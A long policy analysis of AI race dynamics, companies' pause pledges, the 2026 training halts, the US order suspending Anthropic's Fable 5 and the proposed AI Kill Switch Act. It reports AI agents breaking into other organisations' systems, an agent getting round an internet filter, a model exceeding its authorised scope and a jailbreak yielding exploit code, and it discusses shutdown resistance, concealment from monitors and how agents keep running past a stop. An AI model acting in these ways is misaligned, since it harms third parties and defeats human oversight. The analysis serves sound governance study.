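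The post is partly a reply to Leopold Aschenbrenner, who argued in 2024 that a country a few months behind on AGI might stay behind for good, so any arms-control agreement would be extremely unstable. The post correctly shows that the threshold doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose to a rival. But the worse losing would be, the more confident each country must be that the other will stop. Suppose the chance of losing control is 20% and D is nine times W. If losing to a rival is as bad as winning is good, a country should stop as long as it is at least 44% confident that the other will. If losing is five times as bad, it needs to be about 71% confident. So Aschenbrenner's fear doesn't turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, but it makes verifying an agreement much more important.

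A commenter on the post raises a different objection, that leaders may value winning more than the post assumes because a superintelligence could offer them a nearly unlimited lifespan. This would raise W, and therefore the level of danger needed to make stopping attractive.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, look at what happens when one state is ahead. Two of them are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. In their model, each state either pauses or races, and a racer that wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure based on expert surveys. They measure the catastrophe's harm as a multiple of the value of a safe win. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest with little technological uncertainty, a mutual pause is stable under their formulas once the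 harm exceeds about 1.6 times that value. Above about 8.9 times, each state would pause even if the other raced.

Unequal states can face what Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". Suppose the leader has an 88% chance of winning when both states race or both pause, and a catastrophe would be twice as bad as a safe win is good. The leader does best by pausing, whatever its rival does, but the laggard does best by racing, which raises its chance of winning from 12% to about 38%. As with the leader-only floor, only the leader is restrained, but here it restrains itself.

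The two games also differ in who bears the danger. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race as a series of development rounds. A developer that ignores safety moves faster but bears the risk of an accident alone, so fear of an accident can make developers careful without any agreement. In Abraham and colleagues' model, both countries bear the danger if either accelerates, so a country can't protect itself just by being careful. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) presents the arms race as a prisoner's dilemma in which a country's security depends on its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's. The conclusion that everyone must race follows largely because this formula omits the risk of disaster, which would give countries a reason to stop.

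Developers may also disagree about whose AI would be dangerous. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "Saviour's Trap", which arises when developers differ in how much risk they attach to each other's systems. A developer that thinks its own AI would be safer than its rival's has an extra reason to build it first. Two rivals could both have this reason to race, though at least one would be wrong about whose AI is safer.

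### Making cheating unprofitable

A rule deters a company from cheating only if the probability of detection times the penalty is greater than the gain from cheating. If a company could gain $10 billion by secretly breaking a rule and has a 20% chance of being caught, the penalty must be more than $50 billion. With an 80% chance, it must be more than $12.5 billion. A government can't take more from a company than the company has, so if the required fine is larger than that, the government has to improve detection instead.

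Suppose both teams in the race model face a safety floor of 0.5 and e = 1. By secretly going slightly below the floor, the trailing team could overtake the leader and raise its expected score from 0 to about 0.5. If the chance of detection is 25%, the penalty must be above 2, or twice the value of building a safe AI, to deter this. But if the cheater's AI causes a disaster, there may be nobody left to impose the penalty. If the state can punish the team only after a safe win, which happens half the time, the penalty has to be above 4. Early detection allows a much smaller penalty. If inspectors catch the team during development and stop the project, the team also loses the prize, so a penalty above 1.5 is enough at the same 25% chance of detection.

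In an assurance game, a developer that is confident the others are complying needs no penalty to keep it from cheating, because cheating would leave it worse off. But it still needs a way to find out whether the others are complying. Abraham and colleagues also point out that countries can't punish a violation they don't detect.

### Races that unfold over time

In the simplest models, each side chooses once. Real developers can watch each other and change course, and in many repeated games the threat of retaliation is enough to sustain cooperation. But as Abraham and colleagues explain, the arrival of AGI ends the game. In the example with c = 1, suppose careful development also earns 0.2 more than acceleration in every round before AGI arrives. If each country would respond to cheating by accelerating permanently, careful development by both is stable as long as the chance of AGI arriving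 in each round is below about 57%. If the countries instead had to fix their strategies at the start and couldn't retaliate, the limit would be about 17%. If developers come to think that AGI is close, they have less future cooperation to lose, and an agreement that held for years could fail.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can continuously adjust how fast they develop AI. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, on a scale where 1 is a firm's top development speed. If the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. The parameter λ measures the risk of disaster per unit of time. If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't sustain a safe pace together. If λ is above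 (1 − g)α, a permanent race isn't stable. Between those values, either a safe pace or a permanent race is possible. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1.

In the middle range, the outcome depends on what the firms expect of each other and how long cheating takes to notice. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm sees its rival's progress only when the rival deploys a model. With a constant risk of λ = 0.9, a discount rate of 3 and the values above, their formula implies that keeping to the safe pace is worth 0.40 to each firm. Cheating is worth about 0.34 if the rival notices at once, but this rises towards 0.42 as the delay grows. The threat of a race deters cheating only if the delay is less than about 0.6 units of the model's time. These units have no fixed length in months, so a regulator can't use the model to decide how often to inspect. The model does show why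 internal deployment, a developer's use of models it hasn't released, matters for an agreement. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay.

This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information is dangerous because the two models let firms respond to information in different ways. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a team that learns its rival is close can only cut its own safety. In the later model, a firm can also hold back as long as it sees its rival doing the same. A registry is more likely to help developers hold back if its records show whether they are complying, and if developers can expect a response when one of them isn't.

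### Whether "race" is the right picture

Many critics accept the mathematics but think the usual inputs are wrong. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the prospect of a decisive military advantage, which motivates states to race to superintelligence, is also a reason not to race. A rival might go to war to prevent the winner from gaining that advantage, and losing control of such a powerful system would be especially dangerous. On this view, informed and rational states would prefer mutual restraint and would race only if they expected others to. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, similarly finds that conditions for cooperation could emerge when a series of US-China games includes accumulating existential risks.

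Others doubt that coming first is worth so much. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) questions whether the winner could dominate everyone else. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the second country might benefit from the first one's work, which would reduce A − B and could even make it better to come second. *Against racing to AGI* also argues that a race leaves less time for AI systems at each level of capability to help with safety research. This would make any given level of safety harder to reach, whereas Armstrong and colleagues' model holds that difficulty constant.

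Another criticism is that talk of a race helps create one. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), politicians who see AI as an arms race weaken regulation at home and avoid firm commitments abroad, while all praising "responsible AI". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing encourages secrecy and that officials could come to accept a more than 10% risk of losing control rather than fall behind. The model allows for this if people can change the level of enmity, e. With a lead of 0.2, rhetoric that raised e from 0.5 to 1 would increase the risk of disaster from 60% to 80%.

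These criticisms weaken the claim that developers have no choice but to race, but they don't show that developers would be careful if the competition ended. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the effect of competition on firms' speed from the effects of discounting future profits and of the risk each firm imposes on others. A firm without rivals might still hurry because it valued early profits. Roussel and colleagues add that a state is not a single player, since a government facing an election may prefer a quick success to a policy that would serve the country better over decades.

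In an assurance game, developers will race if they expect others to, so calmer language from governments and companies could help. But a developer that planned to cheat would use the same language, so its rivals would have little reason to trust such language unless they could check what the developer was doing.

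## What companies' promises to stop did under competition

Since 2023, leading AI companies have promised not to build or release models that they can't make safe enough. Such a promise is easy to keep until it would mean falling behind. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its promise because of what its rivals might do. That summer, both Anthropic and OpenAI halted some of their work after their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems.

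### The Seoul commitments

The broadest promise dates from 21 May 2024, when the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul that sixteen organisations had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists nine American signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The other seven are Cohere, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung, China's Zhipu.ai, and two from the United Arab Emirates, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute.

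The signatories of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (reproduced by AGORA, 2024) promise that, in the extreme case, they will neither build nor release a model if no safeguard can bring its risks under certain thresholds.

Each company sets its own thresholds. It should take advice from "trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate", and give examples of risks it would find intolerable. The company also tests the model, chooses the safeguards and judges how much risk remains. Two companies with identical models could therefore reach opposite decisions without either breaking its promise. A signatory may also change its approach if it publicly explains why.

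The commitments are voluntary and include no inspector or penalty. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, welcomed them in the government's announcement but said that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them. The commitments also have no clause on shutdown resistance, so each company decides whether a model that evades shutdown poses an intolerable risk.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

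Anthropic had made a more specific promise eight months earlier, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy matched each level of capability with the safeguards needed to keep risk acceptable. PC Gamer quotes the original pledge, in which Anthropic said it would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its progress outran its ability to follow its own safety procedures.

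This pledge seems to have had some effect. Anthropic (2026) credits it with pushing the company to develop better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. The company applied the stricter set of safeguards in May 2025, at a cost it calls reasonable. It also says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version. These are Anthropic's own claims about a period when keeping the promise was manageable.

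Anthropic replaced the pledge on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists safeguards that the company plans to adopt whatever its rivals do, and a more ambitious set for the whole industry that it says it cannot commit to following alone. The company also promises to publish safety goals and regular reports on its models' risks, with outside review of the reports in some cases.

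Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that could double the pace of AI progress, so neither promise covers weaker systems. In the first situation, Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would then wait until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, but only while it believed it had a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can already make that argument. It would then wait until its own precautions were at least as good as theirs.

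Neither promise applies if a careless competitor is close behind, which is when a promise to stop would matter most. Anthropic also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Suppose it has four close competitors, and each independently has an 80% chance of being able to show that its risks are contained. The chance that all four can do so is 41%. If all the developers adopted the same terms, they could race without breaking them, because each would be waiting for evidence from the others.

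### Whether rivals were a good reason

Anthropic mainly argues that the danger depends on what all developers do. If one paused while the others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". But Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. It gave up the pledge because it expected rivals to make keeping it too damaging.

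Anthropic's argument is plausible, but it depends on how rivals would behave. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, a leader that commits to complete safety can lose the race and still lower the risk, because its rival can then win without neglecting safety as much. The argument is stronger if the rival would be reckless even without competitive pressure, or if the leader's safety research helps everyone.

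Anthropic also gave reasons that had little to do with its rivals. It often couldn't tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results weren't enough to show that the risk was high. Slower laboratory studies were also inconclusive, partly because more powerful models were available by the time they ended. Anthropic also found little interest in AI safety in the US federal government, and it doubted that one company could provide the strongest safeguards alone. RAND had described its highest security standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible". So even without competition, the old pledge might have been hard to apply or keep.

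Anthropic was always free to revise its policy, so the change may matter less than it seems. In April 2026 it clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought a pause appropriate, even if the policy didn't require one. But a right to pause gives little assurance to a rival deciding whether to hold back. The earlier pledge was at least a stated duty, but Anthropic withdrew it after 29 months, before reaching the capability levels at which it expected the safeguards to become hardest to provide.

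### The halts of 2026

A few months later, companies did stop some of their work. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause its own training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the American law firm Holland & Knight, adds that OpenAI stopped work on its next model, Astra, slowed its wider development, and paused reinforcement learning, which is training in which a model learns from rewards for what it does.

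The table lists this halt and three others. The details of the August halts come from OpenAI and Anthropic. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) describes the September halt, and Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) covers the cancelled release.

| Company and month | What stopped | For how long | What came before |
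|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release, and its largest planned run of such training | Two weeks for the first; until 28 August for the second | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face |
| Anthropic, August | Outside cybersecurity tests and its riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training environments | Its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests |
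| OpenAI, September | Training, testing and other use of its most capable models with tools | No end date; until OpenAI is confident in added safeguards | An agent in training got round an internet filter and questioned an outside chatbot |
| OpenAI, September | The October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No new date reported | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests |

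OpenAI's September halt was a response to its own agents' behaviour. OpenAI reported that the agent's escape on 20 September triggered the halt, but the Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), linked it to incidents over the summer.

There is no sign that a rival halted its work in response to any of these decisions. Anthropic's August halt overlapped with OpenAI's, but Anthropic had incidents of its own. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September that his company had delayed a model over safety and security concerns, but implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down. Google announced its new flagship model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September, days after OpenAI's second halt, though it restricted access at first.

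The halts contradict the strongest version of the claim that no company can slow down alone. Semafor reported in February that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that slowing down was impossible without help from regulators. OpenAI slowed down without that help, but its August halt lasted two weeks, and it began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Such a short halt is weak evidence of whether a company would keep a promise if that meant losing its lead.

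Most of the halts also came after the harm or the escape. A company whose agents have just attacked another firm has its own reasons to stop, including the need to find out what happened and the risk of a lawsuit or another attack. Those reasons are much weaker when the harm is only forecast or would fall mainly on other people. A rule requiring a halt at a certain level of risk would have to work in those cases. None of the three halts in training or testing appears to have followed from such a rule.

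OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is closer to what the Seoul signatories promised, because it came after a bad test result and before the model's public release. It is perhaps the best evidence that a company will give up a planned product for safety. But OpenAI itself set the standard that the model failed, and it can decide by itself when the model is good enough.

OpenAI's treatment of the earlier GPT-6 Astra shows how much that freedom matters. In August the company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level of cybersecurity risk in its safety framework, and it paused any internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter controls. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra had reached that level. Two days later it began releasing the model, with full cyber capabilities limited to a small group of testers. This may well have been reasonable,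 and it is compatible with the Seoul commitments, which concern the risk that remains after safeguards. It also means that a company can begin releasing a model to customers in the same week it confirms that the model has reached its highest risk level.

### Asking for a way to slow down together

On 28 July 2026, between the Hugging Face incident and OpenAI's August announcement, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at first, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and soon passed 1,200. The signatories listed by Fortune (2026) include Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety.

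The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development if that became necessary, but they did not call for a pause. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they reasoned that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down on its own, and that no tools yet exist for slowing down together.

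They also disagreed about what should follow. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a planned approach to a panicked one. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted the laboratories to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in. In a statement quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI said it believed that the world would need to slow the pace "at some point in the future" and hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. More than a thousand people had agreed that the industry needed a way to slow down, but they had not said when anyone should use it.

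Amodei went further on 12 September in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to Holland & Knight, he argued for acting now because companies were using AI to develop better AI faster, leaving safety research behind, and because the Hugging Face incident had exposed the weakness of existing safeguards. Amodei proposed that companies take enough time to test and secure their strongest models before releasing them or using them to train successors.

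His plan has three steps. First, independent evaluators would work inside the companies, with continuing access to internal systems and training, much like an employee's. He named METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, as one organisation that could do this. Second, companies would coordinate their pace, and third, governments would cooperate across borders. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

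The replies came within hours. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, which was the only promise specific enough for anyone to check. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote that "Dario is right". Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, counts the four biggest laboratories as endorsing a slower pace that day. Zuckerberg expressed scepticism three days later.

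That promise could still be useful. Anthropic's revised policy depends on strong evidence about competitors, which the company mostly lacks, and evaluators inside several companies could provide some of it. They could also notice cheating sooner, as Fudenberg and Koh suggest. How much this helps depends on whether the evaluators may report their findings outside the company and whether companies would let them stay after an unfavourable report.

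Coordination among American companies would also leave out foreign ones. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, Amodei wrote in his essay that he wanted to slow China's progress and widen the American lead. The state newspaper China Daily compared the proposal to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list.

### When slowing down together may be illegal

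Competition law is a more immediate obstacle. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that courts could treat a pacing agreement as a deal among competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. A safety motive does not automatically make such a deal legal. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research some protection, but the firm thinks it would only partly protect a pacing agreement. It advises companies to involve the government and perhaps seek a new exemption.

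Official guidance is scarce. aicentral reports in *The “Safety” Cartel* that in December 2024 the Biden administration withdrew the federal guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which had described kinds of cooperation that the authorities would normally leave alone. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a replacement in 2026, but no new text followed soon after the comment period closed in May.

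A company that pauses by itself doesn't violate the Sherman Act's ban on restraints of trade, because the ban applies only to agreements. But Anthropic found a promise to stop alone too hard to keep. A promise to stop if the others stop would be easier to keep, since no company would fall behind, but it looks much more like the agreement that the law forbids. Announcing such a conditional promise publicly is legally safer than making a private deal, though lawyers may still argue about whether a series of these announcements amounts to an agreement.

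Four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini have already filed a proposed class action against the models' developers, alleging that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development and so reduced the value of paid subscriptions. According to Tom's Hardware, the plaintiffs date the coordination to July and cite a signed statement in which the laboratories admitted "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The plaintiffs accept that development should slow for safety, but object to private companies arranging it among themselves. The allegations are unproven, and the subscribers may struggle to show that an agreement exists. Even so, the risk of damages could deter a company from discussing its training schedule with a rival. Loupia (2026), in *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, reports that American competition specialists had similar fears about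 an unlawful arrangement.

Amodei acknowledged the legal risk and hoped the government would make an exception. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an exemption a ruse. The suspicion is reasonable because, as aicentral points out, a company that helps set a safety threshold gains influence over when a competitor's model can reach the market. An exemption for a few large developers could protect them from smaller competitors while doing little for safety.

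Altman replied that companies could begin without waiting for an exemption or new legislation. He is right about embedded evaluators, which each company can admit on its own, and about safety tests that don't delay other companies' products. An agreed limit on the speed of training is harder to defend. The government could avoid much of the problem by imposing the limit itself, since the companies would be obeying a law instead of making a deal. But President Trump rejected the warnings behind the proposal, calling the idea that AI would take over the world "a HOAX".

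### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump nevertheless signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but it isn't legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but didn't sign. Only five of the sixteen original Seoul signatories joined the accord, and all five are American.

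Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes the accord's four layers. Companies should monitor their models for dangerous capabilities and make sure the models don't break into other systems. An internal team should check that these controls work, and an outside auditor should check them again. An independent committee of the board should receive both sets of findings and see that the company fixes any problems. The signatories will also meet regularly to agree on standards, which could later become law.

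The accord improves on the Seoul commitments in one respect, by giving an outside auditor a defined job. But the government doesn't appoint the auditor and there is no common method for the tests, so a company could choose a lenient auditor. The accord is weaker than the Seoul commitments on stopping, because none of its four layers includes a level of risk at which a company must halt training or withhold a model. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". An auditor who found that a model resisted shutdown would report it to the company's board, and the company would decide whether to keep the model running.

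## Government powers to order a model switched off

A government can take the decision to switch off a model away from the company that runs it. The US Commerce Department did so in June 2026 using an export control law, and Anthropic's two newest models went offline worldwide within hours. Since then, members of Congress and the governor of California have proposed shutdown powers designed for AI.

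### The order of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a directive at 5:21 pm on 12 June to suspend all access by foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off every customer. Its older models remained available.

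In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig said it knew of no earlier case in which the United States had used export controls on a particular frontier model. In this case, the Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company, in confidence and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence to export something. Bloomberg published the letter four days later, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* analyses its legal basis.

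Commerce cited 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, a regulation that restricts exports for military intelligence use in specified countries, including Russia and China. It also cited 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The regulation is an odd choice because the order applied to foreigners from every country and the letter didn't explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible.

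It is also doubtful that using a model counts as exporting it. Under the "deemed export" rule, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States has legally exported it to that person's home country. But a customer who sends a prompt receives an answer, not the model's weights or code. The Commerce Department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, because the controls had not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software online (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026).

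The government could reply in two ways. First, a foreign laboratory can ask a model a huge number of questions and train its own system on the answers, so access might amount to a slow release of the technology. Second, the regulations define "technology" to include information needed to develop controlled items, which could cover an answer that helped someone build a cyberweapon. Harvard Law Review doubts that either argument justifies this order. The deemed-export rule excludes compiled software, even though engineers can, with effort, reconstruct source code from it, and the letter named the models themselves, not particular outputs. Rozenshtein, a law professor, considers the authority at least plausible. A former Commerce adviser quoted by Gizmodo thought the letter was so badly drafted that it might not have restricted chatbot access at all.

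No court had settled the matter when Anthropic complied. The company Legion Legaltech sued the government on 23 June. Four House members from both parties had already asked, in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), whether Commerce had followed the statute's process of interagency review and public notice. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law didn't require one, according to S&P Global (2026).

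### Why it ended, and whether rivals had the same weakness

The order arose from concern about a "jailbreak", a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. Amazon researchers had found that they could get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. David Sacks, a former White House AI czar, said the jailbreak could make a cyberweapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, and that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known.

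On 26 June, Commerce let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, quotes the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, as finding "appropriate safeguards" in place for "certain trusted partners". Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day, after the public had been without it for a little under three weeks.

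Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) attributes the outcome to work with the government on a new filter, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick's explanation was that the government had spent two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Another developer could not tell from that explanation what it would have to fix, or how well, to avoid a similar order.

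Rival systems probably had the same weakness. Anthropic reports that its Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. The four House members asked Commerce whether it had evaluated all models against the same standard, but Rozenshtein writes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities.

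The order bound one developer while its competitors kept selling. That is about the worst way to stop a model in a race, because the company that stops loses customers and the capability remains available elsewhere. But Anthropic claimed that applying the standard to everyone would essentially halt all new releases by frontier developers.

The order was also poorly suited to a model that resists shutdown. It restricted foreigners' access, so Anthropic's American staff could lawfully have kept both models running inside the company. If a model were working against its developer, those internal copies would need to be shut down first.

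### What a switch stops

Anthropic could act within hours because it or its business partners controlled the computers its models ran on. It sold Fable 5 through its own website and the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so a complete shutdown involved several companies' machines.

A popular model runs as many identical copies. Each copy is a set of weights loaded into the memory of one or more servers, and a routing program sends each customer's request to a free copy. The simplest way to switch the model off is to block customers' requests, but the copies stay loaded, and the developer's staff and agents may still reach them by another route.

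To stop inference altogether, the operator has to end the program that runs the weights on every server and disable the management software, which would otherwise treat each stopped copy as a fault and start a new one. The weights would still be on disk, and anyone with access to the files and enough chips could load them again.

When a model runs on thousands of servers, a stop command is likely to fail on at least one. Suppose a model runs on 10,000 servers and the command works on each with a probability of 99.99%. If failures are independent, the chance that every server stops is only about 37%, and on average one keeps running. The operator therefore needs an independent count of the servers still running the model after it sends the command.

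Agents are harder to stop than chatbots. The model may run in a data centre while the program that carries out its requests runs on a customer's machine. Once the model stops, the program receives no new instructions, but any script or scheduled task the agent has already started will keep running. The program may also be set to switch to another model, so the agent could continue its task even after the first model was successfully shut down. Greenberg Traurig advised Anthropic's customers to check for such "fallback" settings, and Anthropic itself sends requests blocked by Fable 5's filter to Opus 4.8.

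Blocking the agent's credentials deals with part of this problem. MuleSoft, which sells such a switch, claims in Axios that its kill order holds even if the agent tries to evade it. That can be true only for accounts and connections the switch controls. Neither type of switch can disable a copy of the weights on somebody else's computers.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) in the House on 23 July 2026. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) says the Commerce Department had "to awkwardly use an export law" in June. The bill would let the secretary of homeland security order a shutdown through CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency.

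The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) applies to AI systems developed using more than $100 million worth of computing power at American cloud prices. If renting one H100 chip costs $2 an hour, that sum buys 50 million chip-hours, or about 23,000 chips running for three months. The bill covers a company only if it operates the system, offers it to third parties, and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Companies that provide a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

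These tests exempt some developers that could matter a great deal. A company could spend a billion dollars on training and still be exempt if it sold nothing and used the model only for its own research. A state laboratory would probably be exempt for the same reason. In the race model, an exempt developer close behind the leaders can be the most dangerous one.

Whether the Act covers a new model also depends on whether officials apply the revenue test to each model or to the company as a whole. Fable 5 had earned nothing in the calendar year before its release, so under a model-by-model test the Act would not have covered it on the day Commerce acted against it. This gap would mostly close if a company's older models brought all its expensive models under the Act. The wording seems to allow either reading. CISA could settle the question by rule, because the Act requires it to update the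 definitions within 90 days and every year after that.

A company under the Act would have to maintain the technical ability to do four things:

- stop the system's inference;
- end users' access to it;
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that pose a risk;
- shut the system down.

CISA would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the system, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving services that depend on it to a backup. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) stresses that officials would issue the order and the company would carry it out on its own servers, so there would be no button in a government building.

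The Act does not explicitly require a company to prove in advance that its switch works. It also excuses a violation caused by a technical defect if the company fixes the defect within 30 days of discovering it. A company whose switch failed in an emergency might therefore escape a fine by repairing it in that time.

### Which incidents allow an order

The company must report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning of it. The Act defines four kinds:

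- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one;
- conduct the developer or operator did not intend that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of its capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

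The Act would therefore require companies to report shutdown resistance, but it does not forbid anyone to build or sell a model prone to it. All four definitions exclude events during "red-teaming or other structured testing", so a developer that saw its model sabotage shutdown in nine tests out of ten could release it without telling the government. The exclusion has some justification, since developers who had to report every bad result might run fewer tests. But officials might first learn of the problem when the model resisted a real customer or operator.

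The secretary may issue an order only after determining, in consultation with the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, that a covered incident "has occurred". Evidence of a credible risk is not enough. In the bill, such evidence matters only for the technical abilities that CISA must consider requiring, which range from slowing a system to shutting it down. Some supporters describe a wider power. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a campaign group, says in the sponsors' announcement that the government could act when a system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm".

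Sabotage or concealment counts as an incident even if nobody gets hurt, so this limit is less severe than it sounds. But if a whistleblower showed officials convincing evidence that a model was about to cause a disaster, and the model had not yet done anything on the list, the secretary would have to rely on persuasion or some other law.

A company that receives an order must comply as soon as practicable, notify users where it can, and confirm that it has acted. It must also preserve the model's weights and operating records, which lets investigators study what went wrong and officials reverse a mistaken order. Someone then has to protect the stored weights from theft and premature restart. CISA would check compliance through audits, operating data or inspections.

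The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. If the secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The company also has 60 days from the order to challenge it in a federal appeals court.

### Would it have covered the Hugging Face attack?

Lieu's office claims that the bill addresses both the Fable dispute and the attack on Hugging Face, but it is unclear whether the bill would have covered either.

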